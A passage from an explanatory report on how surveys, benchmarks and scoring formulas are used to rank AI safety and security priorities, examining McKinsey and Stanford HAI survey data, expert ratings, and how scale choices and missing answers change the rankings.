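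All the developers worked for IBM, which had an AI ethics board and its own tools for governing AI. Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on risks, so a typical developer elsewhere may think about them less. Lee, who did all the interviews, and the two others who labelled the transcripts also worked at IBM at the time. They discussed the labels and themes with authors from outside the company to limit bias, but the developers may still have been more guarded, or more candid, with a colleague than with a stranger. The counts also depend on what came up in an hour of conversation, so a developer who never mentioned attackers may still fear them.

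### What benchmark developers say about safety benchmarks

Outsiders often judge whether a model behaves safely by using *safety benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index used four sets of these benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers, four of them in industry, between November 2025 and January 2026.

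The five wanted benchmarks to measure progress and allow comparisons between companies. One also hoped the benchmarks would hold model developers to account in a way the developers could not influence. But several did not know whether anyone used their benchmark. One had posted it online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any model developer had adopted it.

Those in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests built from users' conversations and feedback, and on *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They did not use published benchmarks for these decisions. One of the five thought that companies often publicised benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign", and another feared that a good score could give developers a false sense of safety.

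Published benchmarks also go out of date, because their questions can end up in the training data of new models, which then score well without being any safer. One person estimated an expiry date for each benchmark and updated it regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, because it would cost a lot and they saw little reward for it.

Developers also find it hard to decide what counts as a safe answer. One who worked on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and ran several rounds of training and discussion to bring their labels closer together. Another considered such disagreement informative, since a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean little in another, a difference that a single score can hide.

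A sample of five people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media, cannot represent a whole profession. The participants' benchmarks mostly covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, where people disagree about the right answer. Tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons may have different problems.

Companies' own publications fit what the five described. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), looked for seven well-known models' results on nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. Most of the results were missing, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two benchmarks. Nearly all the developers, however, published scores on tests of general ability. Stanford HAI cautions that the developers do run safety tests internally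 but seldom report them in a form that outsiders can compare.

### Which risks organisations say they are reducing

The AI Index also includes a much larger survey, which it ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. It covered about 500 organisations in many industries between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*. None of the responses came from China. Respondents were responsible for, or expert in, governing AI, managing its risks or deciding on AI investments. Most of their organisations probably use AI that others built, and the published results do not separate these organisations from companies that build models.

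Respondents indicated which of 15 risks they considered relevant and which their organisation was actively reducing. The last two columns show the difference between these shares, in percentage points:

| Risk | Relevant | Actively reducing | Difference | Difference a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 13 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 13 |
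| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 14 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 | 19 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | Not asked |
| Organisation's reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 | 14 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 14 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 | 5 |
| Misuse of resources | 27% | 18% | 9 | Not asked |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% | 5 | 8 |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 8 | 12 |
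| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 | 7 |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 | -3 |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 1 | 4 |

The widest difference is for systems that act autonomously in unintended ways, the risk most closely tied to agents. McKinsey's article instead highlights intellectual property and privacy, which fits the previous year's figures better, when the difference for intellectual property was 19 points. With only about 500 respondents, chance could easily explain a difference of 13 points rather than 15, so the exact order matters little.

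The differences also understate how many organisations do not work on a risk they consider relevant. A year earlier, 9% were working on physical safety but only 6% considered it relevant, so some organisations work on risks they do not consider relevant, perhaps because a law requires it. In the differences, these organisations offset those that consider a risk relevant but do not work on it. For inaccuracy, the share that considered the risk relevant but was not actively working on it could be between 3% and 29%.

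The gap between the share of organisations that consider a problem relevant and the share working on it can shrink even when fewer organisations are working on it. For privacy, the gap fell from 14 points to 10 because the share that considered it relevant fell from 60% to 54%, while the share working on it fell from 46% to 44%.

The wording of the questions limits what can be concluded from the answers. McKinsey's article refers to "highly relevant" risks and the AI Index only to "relevant" ones, and respondents could select more risks under the weaker wording. "Relevant" also encourages people to think about their own organisation. A retailer with a customer service chatbot has good reason to worry about wrong answers but little reason to worry about national security. Job displacement, the environment and political stability are near the bottom of the table, much as the IBM developers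 paid little attention to harm beyond their products. These low figures do not show that managers think the harms are small. "Actively reducing" a risk can mean anything from one training course to a complete redesign, so the difference between the share of respondents who call a risk relevant and the share who are reducing it does not measure how far safeguards fall short.

When asked about the main obstacles to responsible use of AI, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, and 48% named a lack of resources or budget. In the same survey, the share of organisations with AI incidents that rated their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. But only 8% of organisations, about 40, reported any incidents, so the drop amounts to roughly four organisations if the earlier sample was about the same size.

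*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a newer McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries conducted in May and June 2026, is larger but less useful for this purpose. It covers which risks organisations were working to reduce but not which they considered relevant, so the gap between the two cannot be calculated. It compares 92 "high performers", which credited AI with at least 5% of their operating profit and significant value, with everyone else. The high performers were much more likely to be working on unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. They were also more than three times as likely to be using agents at scale in most parts of the business, and companies without agents have little reason to guard against such actions.

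### Companies that build models

Companies that build AI models have described their safeguards to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, through a voluntary reporting scheme based on the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses reports from 20 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part (OECD, 2025), along with telecommunications companies, advisory firms and universities, so the group is not limited to companies that build models. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a new version of the scheme that should bring in a still wider range of organisations.

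Many of the organisations reported attacking their own systems to test them and using AI tools to understand how their models behave. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the larger developers tended to have more advanced assessments of risks to society as a whole. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information with clients through contracts, which is closer to how the IBM teams worked.

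This could mean that the largest developers take a broader view of harm than product teams do. It could also come from the questions, since companies in the scheme compare their practices with an international code, while Lee and colleagues asked people about one product. Companies also write these reports knowing that others will read them, as they do when they answer the AI Safety Index's questionnaire. The reports describe practices without ranking risks, so they don't show which risk a frontier developer would address if it could address only one.

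### Employees of frontier developers

Staff may give a different account from their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter that Fortune (2026) presents as a sign of growing concern. The number of signatures does not show what share of staff agree, because those who didn't sign include both people who disagree and people who fear for their jobs.

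An anonymous survey could avoid the second problem. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, has designed one and promised a report, but had released no results by early December 2026. The survey is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their employers handle concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI plans to filter out impostors with questions about details only insiders would know.

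## How the ratings are combined into priorities

A funder could now have four ratings for a problem: how important it is, how much progress $10 million would bring, how much work others already do on it, and how well developers handle it. To decide what to pay for, the funder has to combine these ratings into one ranking of problems. Researchers multiply the ratings, divide them, subtract one from another, or sort the problems into categories. The choice of method can change which problem ranks first, even if the ratings stay the same.

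### Importance times tractability

O'Brien and colleagues calculate their promise score like this:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

Multiplication makes sense for actual quantities. If solving a problem would save 1,000 lives and a $10 million grant would solve a tenth of it, the grant would save 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 lives. If the grant would solve none of the problem, the product would be zero, however many lives were at stake. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a similar effect because they think an area must do well on both questions to deserve priority.

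Unlike lives and fractions, ratings from 1 to 5 can't be zero. The lowest tractability rating is 1, so a vital problem that $10 million would not help at all still scores 5 × 1 = 5, which is more than the 4.84 scored by a problem rated 2.2 on both questions.

The same answers could just as well run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". That takes one point off every rating, and it can reverse the order:

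| | Importance | Tractability | Product, scale of 1 to 5 | Product, scale of 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 4.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 × 1.0 = 3.5 |
| Problem B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 1.9 × 2.0 = 3.8 |

Writing I for importance and T for tractability shows why:

(I − 1) × (T − 1) = I × T − (I + T) + 1

Starting the scale at 0 subtracts the sum of the two ratings from their product. This lowers problem A's product by 6.5 and problem B's by 5.9. When two problems have similar products, the one with more unequal ratings has the larger sum, so a scale that starts at 1 favors problems that are very important but very hard to solve.

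The published ranking holds up fairly well on a scale from 0 to 4. The top five areas and the eight that O'Brien and colleagues called important but not tractable all stay in the same order. Areas in the middle of the ranking are more likely to swap places, since their scores are probably closer together.

O'Brien and colleagues also multiplied the group's average ratings for importance and tractability instead of averaging each specialist's product. If one specialist rates an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5, both averages are 3 and the promise score is 9. Each specialist's own product is only 5, and neither thinks the area is a good use of money.

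### Importance divided by effort and existing work

Gekker and colleagues used division to rank 68 AI security projects by cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The 14 workshop participants rated importance, and seven other experts rated effort, which covers organisational difficulty as well as money. Two researchers counted existing efforts on each project by searching academic papers, government reports, company blogs and code repositories from about the past five years. They counted an effort only if it aimed at that particular project and was large enough to make substantial progress, so they excluded student projects and papers that proposed an idea without building anything.

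The "+ 1" stands for the new project that someone might fund. If four efforts exist, the new one would be one of five, so its score is a fifth of the value. A single existing effort therefore halves a project's score, even if that effort achieves nothing.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had read in the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4 in the average.

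The two rankings look very different. The appendices do not list the effort scores or the counts of existing efforts, but dividing importance by cost-effectiveness recovers the divisor, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one. These are nine of the 20 projects with published scores:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Divisor (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
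| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | 330 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 46.00 | 0.03 | 1,500 |
| Confidential computing (running models inside sealed hardware) | 42.73 | 0.02 | 2,100 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| Specifications for top-tier security red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
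| Incident response recommendations | 11.50 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Shared hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |

The resource hub, a public collection of guidance and training materials, ranks first of the 20 projects for cost-effectiveness but last for importance. Importance varies about fivefold across the projects, while the divisor varies several hundredfold, so the divisor largely determines the cost-effectiveness ranking. Gekker and colleagues report that the counts of existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs, so the ranking depends mostly on how much effort seven people thought each project would take.

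A ratio also doesn't account for how much useful work a project offers. The hub may be the best use of the first few months of effort, but a second hub would add little. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the company's summary of the paper, describes the most cost-effective projects as foundations that the field lacks, and notes that many of the most important projects are among the hardest to carry out. The cost-effectiveness list is not a reason for a funder who can afford both kinds of project to skip the deterrence strategy.

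### One rating that decides first place

For the hub, only one set of ratings produces both the published average and the published spread. Twelve participants scored it. One gave it a 5, one a 4, five a 3, four a 2 and one a 1. On the stretched scale, the average is

(100 + 10 + 5 × 1 + 4 × 0 − 10) ÷ 12 = 105 ÷ 12 = 8.75

Dividing this by the unrounded value of the table's 3.8 gives the published 2.29. The twelve averaged 2.75 on the original scale, below the midpoint.

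The single rating of 5 contributed 100 of the 105 points. If that rating had been a 4, the average importance would have been 1.25 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.33. The hub would have fallen from first place to eleventh or lower.

Stretching the scale also put the deterrence strategy at the top of the importance list. Nine people rated it, and four gave it a 5. On the original scale it averaged 4.0, behind confidential computing (about 4.4), sharing threat intelligence (about 4.3) and rules for agents (about 4.25). Those three had fewer low ratings but a smaller share of 5s.

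The stretched scale makes sense if participants really meant that a 5 was ten times as important as a 4. In that case, the original numbers would badly understate the best projects, and dividing them by effort would mean little. But the method relies on participants following the scoring guide closely, because a 5 given out of mild enthusiasm counts as much as one meant literally. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the stretching may amplify extreme ratings.

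The published lists don't follow the scores exactly either. The top ten for cost-effectiveness leaves out auditing protocols, which ranked second, because they were already on the importance list. Red-teaming specifications therefore move up from third to second. After merging the three projects on sharing information, the team filled the gap with background checks for staff, which had ranked eleventh.

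### Counting work instead of rating it

Gekker and colleagues measured neglect by counting projects. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) instead searched for keywords in developers' technical documents and in the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. They wanted to know how much attention developers and researchers pay to addiction to AI assistants and to *deskilling*, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

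Using paper counts in the cost-effectiveness formula would produce extreme results. Deskilling would have a multiplier of 1, while a topic with 199 papers would have a multiplier of 200. That topic would need to be 200 times as important as deskilling to tie with it at the same level of effort. Counting large projects instead of papers would make the difference much smaller. The result also depends on how broadly the researchers define a topic, because broad topics include more existing work than narrow ones.

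Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. Companies work first on risks that the law covers and on problems that would put customers off. Academics depend on the industry's resources and follow its interests. The reason that matters most for the formula is that researchers prefer problems where they expect quick progress. Toxicity is visible in a single answer, while lost skills show up only over many conversations, if at all.

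If people avoid a problem because it is hard, the small amount of existing work on it partly reflects its difficulty. The formula then raises the problem's score for being neglected, and the effort rating has to lower it again. That works only if the people rating effort can judge the difficulty accurately, which is hard when almost nobody has worked on the problem.

### The commercial interests behind the agenda

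Besides Irregular's staff, co-author Everett Smith has a stake in the paper's recommendations, as a co-founder of Watertight AI, a startup that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. According to the disclosure statement, four of the priority areas match services that Irregular sells: auditing protocols, red-teaming specifications, security standards and public-private partnerships. Three more match Watertight's products: the risk framework for agents, the rules for what agents may do, and mathematical proofs of security properties. These seven are among the 18 areas in the final agenda, and five of them are among the ten on the importance list.

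RAND's reviewers read this disclosure before assessing the paper and had to check whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the interested parties.

The formula does not look designed to favour either company. The projects that came first on the two lists, the deterrence strategy and the resource hub, have no obvious connection to what either company sells. Company interests could more easily have influenced the results earlier, when Irregular and RAND researchers wrote the initial list of projects and merged duplicates, or later, when authors chose what to recommend within each area. People also tend to start companies in areas they already consider important, so some overlap would exist even without bias.

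### Importance minus effectiveness

A gap score is meant to find problems that matter but that nobody handles well:

gap = importance − effectiveness

Suppose raters give one problem 4.5 for importance and 3.5 for effectiveness, and another problem 3.0 and 1.5. The gaps are 1.0 and 1.5, so the less important problem ranks first because people handle it badly. The gap also doesn't account for tractability. Developers may handle a problem badly because nobody knows how to do better, in which case more money may not help.

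*Privacy Ethics Alignment in AI* (2025) includes a small example in which the same groups of people answered both questions. Each group rated how important it is for AI systems to be open about their use of data, and how transparent they considered AI systems at present. The gaps are calculated from the group averages:

| Group | Importance of transparency | Current transparency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
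| Parents and educators | 4.34 | 1.96 | 2.38 |
| AI professionals | 4.17 | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| Young people | 4.19 | 2.41 | 1.78 |

All three groups see a wide gap. They nearly agree about importance, so almost all the variation in the last column comes from how they rate current transparency. The same thing happens in any survey where people call almost everything important, as Zhang and colleagues' respondents did. Subtracting effectiveness ratings from nearly identical importance ratings would reverse the effectiveness ranking.

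Gap scores also contain more noise than the ratings that go into them. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences, with the rest coming from chance and error. If the two sets of ratings vary by the same amount and their errors are unrelated, then

reliability of the gap = (average reliability of the two ratings − their correlation) ÷ (1 − their correlation)

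If two sets of ratings each have a reliability of 0.8 and their correlation is 0.6, the reliability of the gap score is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Half of the variance in the gap score is then noise, even though both sets of ratings are fairly reliable.

The 0.5 can be derived by giving each set of ratings a variance of 1, made up of 0.8 real variation and 0.2 noise. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the gap between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. Subtraction removes much of what the two ratings have in common, but unrelated errors do not cancel, so the noise adds up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is half of 0.8. The gap would be as reliable as the ratings themselves if they were uncorrelated, and entirely noise if their correlation were 0.8.

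Importance and effectiveness ratings may well be correlated, because people tend to work on what they consider important. This tendency can be strong. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations that consider a risk relevant and the share working on it have a correlation of about 0.987 across 15 risks. With about 500 respondents, each set of shares has a reliability of about 0.993, counting only the chance involved in who was surveyed. But the formula gives the differences between the shares a reliability of only (0.993 − 0.987) ÷ (1 − 0.987), or about 0.46.

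That figure is probably somewhat too low, because the same people answered both questions and some of their errors cancel. But it shows how noisy the differences can be even when the data in both columns are very good. McKinsey's finding that action lags behind awareness for nearly every risk is much more reliable than any ranking of risks by the size of the lag.

### When the two ratings come from different people

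No published survey appears to have the same people rate both how important each AI safety problem is and how effectively frontier developers address it. Neither the 53 specialists nor the Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues rated how well existing safeguards work, and the AI Safety Index's reviewers graded companies without rating how important each domain is. The McKinsey survey comes closest, but it was not aimed at frontier developers and did not cover whether an organisation's work on a risk succeeded.

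A gap score for frontier developers therefore has to combine importance ratings from one study with effectiveness ratings from another, and the items rarely match. For example, "oversight and monitoring of AI agents", which averaged 4.67, has no counterpart among the Index's six domains, and a B- for safety frameworks covers many research areas at once.

Groups also use rating scales differently. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), AI practitioners rated values such as fairness and accountability as less important, on average, than a representative sample of the American public did. Suppose the public rates the importance of privacy 4.5, while practitioners rate its importance 4.0 and its current protection 3.5. The gap between importance and protection is 1.0 using the public's importance rating and 0.5 using the practitioners'. Half of the larger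 gap comes from the two groups' disagreement about importance.

Combining the public's importance ratings with practitioners' effectiveness ratings would move privacy, safety and performance up the list, because the difference between the public's and practitioners' importance ratings was especially large for those three. If the public's ratings were instead half a point higher on everything, all the gaps would grow equally and the order would stay the same.

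Because different people rated importance and effectiveness, the results also don't show how any one person would rate both. If half the raters give a problem 5 for importance and half give it 1, and the effectiveness ratings split the same way, the average gap is zero. That could mean everyone thinks the effort matches the need, or that half the raters see an urgent problem that nobody handles and the other half see a trivial problem that receives far too much attention. A researcher could tell these situations apart if one group answered both questions.

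Asking the same people both questions also has a drawback, because one judgment can affect the other. Lee and colleagues found this among the IBM developers, 14 of whom considered how robust their system was when they ranked its risks. One worried less about an agent calling its tools wrongly because the team had already adopted an established method for building agents. That developer's ranking already took the safeguard into account, so subtracting an effectiveness rating from it would count the safeguard twice.

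The definition of importance can cause the same double counting. If importance means the harm that solving a problem would prevent, a problem that developers have mostly solved already has little importance. A survey could avoid this by asking first how much harm would occur without safeguards, and then what share of it existing safeguards prevent. If the answers were 1,000 deaths and 60%, the remaining harm would be 1,000 × (1 − 0.6) = 400 deaths. Multiplication is the right calculation for quantities like these, and the subtraction in a gap score only roughly approximates it.

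### Sorting problems into four boxes

A researcher can plot importance against effectiveness instead of calculating a score, and divide the chart into four boxes. John Martilla and John James introduced this method, *importance-performance analysis*, in a 1977 marketing article that used customers' ratings of a car dealer's service department. They labelled the boxes "Concentrate here" (important, done badly), "Keep up the good work" (important, done well), "Low priority" (unimportant, done badly) and "Possible overkill" (unimportant, done well).

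Plotting importance against effectiveness keeps both ratings visible, so a serious problem that people handle fairly well does not get the same score as a minor one that they handle badly. Martilla and James treated the placement of the dividing lines as a matter of judgment, and later users of the method have disagreed about it. Some put the lines at the middle of the rating scale, and others put them at the average of the ratings. Another option is a single diagonal line where importance equals effectiveness, so that every problem whose importance exceeds its effectiveness rating needs more work.

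Here are four imaginary problems on scales from 1 to 5:

| Problem | Importance | Effectiveness | Lines at the midpoint (3) | Lines at the averages (3.95 and 2.95) | Diagonal line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 3.4 | Keep up the good work | Keep up the good work | Needs more work |
| B | 4.2 | 2.8 | Concentrate here | Concentrate here | Needs more work |
| C | 3.6 | 2.4 | Concentrate here | Low priority | Needs more work |
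| D | 3.4 | 3.2 | Keep up the good work | Possible overkill | Needs more work |

The three ways of drawing the lines give problem D three different priorities from the same two ratings. Lines at the midpoint work poorly when people rate nearly everything as important, because almost every problem lands in the two upper boxes. Lines at the averages always spread the problems out, but they also always make some problems look unimportant, even when every problem on the list is serious. The diagonal is a gap score drawn as a picture, so it has the same noise.

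A problem near a dividing line on a priority chart can change boxes if its rating changes by a tenth of a point. O'Brien and colleagues' eight "highly important" but "not tractable" areas effectively form one box of such a chart, with tractability in place of effectiveness.

Saeri and colleagues drew a chart of this kind in their study of company documents. One axis shows how likely the Delphi experts thought each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030, and the other shows what share of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledge that risk. The researchers put the dividing lines at the medians, so about half the risks had to fall on each side of each line.

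The chart separates widely acknowledged risks from the rest at the median share of companies acknowledging a risk, which was 9%. Disinformation therefore counts as widely acknowledged, although only 12 of the 100 companies mention it. If the line were at 50%, no risk would count, since even discrimination, the most acknowledged risk, reached 41%. About a third of the companies acknowledged no AI risks.

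Some results do not depend on where the dividing lines are drawn. Experts rated power centralization, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities among the five most severe risks, yet none of the 100 companies acknowledged the first two and only four acknowledged the third. Weapons and cyberattacks, also in the top five, was the second most acknowledged risk, at 35%. Across all the risks, severity and acknowledgement had a rank correlation of −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with companies acknowledging more severe risks somewhat less often or slightly more often.

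One axis of the chart shows experts' judgments of harm to the whole world, while the other is based on companies' disclosures, which tend to cover risks that could hurt their own finances. A food manufacturer has little reason to write about a race between AI developers, so a low share for competitive dynamics across 100 large companies is not strong evidence that the problem is neglected.

Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, a risk that the experts considered developers highly responsible for addressing. The sample omits several leading developers because it included only companies listed on a stock exchange.

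## How uncertain and missing answers are handled

In most of these surveys, some people gave no number, and the researchers had to leave them out of the average, estimate their answers or drop the question. A table of means seldom shows which they did, and the choice can move an item from the top of a ranking to the middle.

### Neutral, don't know, skipped and never shown

Suppose a survey includes the statement "AI companies should have a chief risk officer", and four people take no side. Ana has thought it over and finds the arguments balanced, so she picks "neutral". Ben has no idea what a chief risk officer does and picks "don't know". Carla is late for a meeting and leaves the question blank. Dev never sees it because he said he knew about computer hardware, so the software showed him only hardware questions.

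Ana has an opinion, which counts as a 3 in the mean. Ben has no opinion yet but might form one if someone explained the job. Carla may have a strong opinion, but the researchers can't know what it is. Dev's answer is blank only because of how the researchers divided up the questions.

If three other people answer 5, 5 and 4, the mean including Ana's answer is 4.25, and Ben, Carla and Dev don't affect it. If the survey had no don't-know option, Ben might choose "neutral" instead, and the mean would drop to 4.0 although nobody's opinion had changed.

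### One question, several results

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few papers with enough published detail to show how much the handling of uncertain and missing answers matters. It reports an April and May 2023 survey that asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and nonprofits whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Opinions that old are a poor guide to what experts think now, but the tables are still useful for learning about method because they give the number of people who chose each answer to each statement, with a separate column for "I don't know".

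The item with the most don't-knows was that these companies should adopt *enterprise risk management*, a single system for handling risk across a whole organisation. Of the 51 people, 29 agreed, six were neutral, three disagreed and 13 did not know. The share who agreed depends on what happens to the 13:

- Leaving them out gives 29 of 38, or 76%.
- Counting them as people who did not agree gives 29 of 51, or 57%.
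- Allowing for every possibility gives a range, from 57% if none of the 13 would agree to 82% (42 of 51) if all of them would.

Leaving people out amounts to assuming that they would have split the same way as everyone else, which is hard to judge here. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know what enterprise risk management was, or had not heard of the two frameworks named as examples, and they regret not describing it more simply. Someone who learned what it meant might welcome it or think it was bureaucracy. Eight of the 13 worked at AI companies, which would have to adopt the system.

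The researchers used both rules in the same paper. They left don't-knows out of the means but kept them in the percentages, so enterprise risk management has a mean equal to "somewhat agree" and also the fourth-lowest share of agreement on the list. Here is the same calculation for four more items:

| Companies should... | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Don't know | Agreement, don't-knows left out | Agreement, don't-knows counted as not agreeing | Agreement if all don't-knows agreed |
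|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt enterprise risk management | 29 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 76% | 57% | 82% |
| Notify a government body before releasing a powerful model | 37 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Comply with information security standards | 40 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 91% | 78% | 92% |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 21 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 64% | 57% | 68% |
| Notify other AI companies before releasing a powerful model | 16 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 50% | 42% | 58% |

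If "don't know" answers are excluded, enterprise risk management is about as popular as notifying a government body. If they are included, it trails by 16 points and ties at 57% with the rule against big jumps in capability. Support for enterprise risk management is that low mostly because many people could not answer. The figure for the capability rule is due more to people who disagreed or were neutral, and the rule had twice as many opponents among fewer respondents.

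Notifying other companies was the only item without majority support. Exactly half of respondents supported it once "don't know" answers were excluded, so one neutral respondent switching to support would have given it a majority.

People could also skip 20 of the 50 items, and each of those has 12 to 15 blanks. The number of "don't know" answers varied much more, from 0 to 13. Probably about the same dozen people skipped most of the optional questions, while "don't know" answers depended on the question. If so, people mainly left blanks because they were short of time, and excluding the blanks does little harm as long as busy people hold similar views to everyone else. Without that assumption, support for notifying other companies among all 51 respondents could be from 31% to 69%.

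### Rules in the more recent surveys

O'Brien and colleagues let specialists choose their own fields, so most answers are missing because the specialist never saw the question. The published tables give the number of ratings for each area but not the number of "don't know" responses. An area with four ratings could have been seen by four people who all rated it, or by ten people of whom six could not answer.

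They also dropped the 29 of 105 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. One of these was testing whether AI can automate AI research. Three other kinds of test in the same category finished in the top five, each with three or four raters. With one or two more answers, this area would have appeared in the ranking too, perhaps near the top. The rule also removed methods for reducing the concentration of power, a risk that the Delphi experts later placed among the five most severe. O'Brien and colleagues list all the dropped areas in an appendix.

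Gekker and colleagues left missing scores out of the mean. A 4 out of 5 counts as only 10 on the stretched scale, so a project with a high average does better when a participant leaves it blank than when that participant gives it a 4. Only nine of the 14 workshop participants scored the project that ranked first for importance, the national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. If a tenth had given it a 4, its average would have fallen from 46.89 to 43.2, below the projects on sharing threat intelligence (46.75) and on rules for AI agents (46.00).

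In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues had experts rate only the risks they claimed to know about. They required at least ten ratings per risk, and between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. If the same minimum had applied to both questions in the specialists' survey, only 13 of the 105 research areas would have met it.

The width of the intervals that Saeri and colleagues published depends on both how many people answered and how much they disagreed. The intervals for dangerous capabilities, rated by 120 experts, and competitive dynamics, rated by 68, are both about 9.5 percentage points wide, so the smaller group must have agreed more closely.

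Experts could answer "don't know" about who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it. For severity, they could express doubt by spreading their 100 points over more of the five levels. This works well for someone who knows the subject but finds the future hard to predict, and badly for someone who has no idea. That person would naturally put 20 points on each level, which amounts to a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the highest average in the study (21.5%).

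If a quarter of the people rating a risk answered this way and the rest put the chance of catastrophe at 7%, the average would be 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 7 = 10.25%, which would push the risk over the study's 10% mark. There may have been few such answers, since everyone had claimed some knowledge of the risks they rated. The study's data are public, so a researcher could count these answers.

### When three people decide the ranking

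The top research area in the specialists' survey, forecasting new abilities, had a promise score of 21.25, based on only three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of the three had been a 3, the mean would have been 4.33 and the score 18.42, below the fifth-place area's 19.13. The same change to one of the 16 importance ratings for detecting hidden capabilities would have lowered that area's score only from 18.59 to 18.06.

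The fourth specialist rated the area's tractability but not its importance, and may have skipped the importance question or answered "don't know". An importance rating from that person could have put the area's score anywhere from 17.00 to 21.25, and its rank anywhere from first to joint fourteenth. The bottom of that range is unlikely, because few specialists would strongly disagree that their own field is important.

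A bootstrapped interval for importance would have run from 5.00 to 5.00, as though the answer were certain, because every panel resampled from three 5s consists of 5s. A minimum number of raters is therefore needed as well as an interval.

Areas rated by few people also tend to end up at the extremes of a ranking, because a few unusually generous or harsh raters can decide the mean. The eight areas in the survey with only three importance ratings ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76. Some of this probably reflects real opinion, since the last three are all theory of deep learning, which specialists may well consider remote from preventing disasters. But if group size had no effect, at least one or two of the eight should have ranked somewhere in the middle.

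One remedy is to require more raters. Another, which some film-rating websites use, is to add a few imaginary raters who give every item the average score. They barely change the score of an area with 16 real raters, but they pull the score of an area with three a long way towards the average. The table compares the published ranking with one that requires at least five raters on both questions and one that adds three imaginary raters. The imaginary raters give every area 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability, roughly the averages across all 76 areas.

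| Area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Published rank | Rank with at least five raters | Rank with three average raters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities | 3, 4 | 1 | Dropped | 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | 3, 3 | 2 | Dropped | 8 |
| Tests for deception and similar behaviour | 4, 4 | 3 | Dropped | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9, 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
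| Cyber tests | 4, 4 | 5 | Dropped | 9 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16, 16 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

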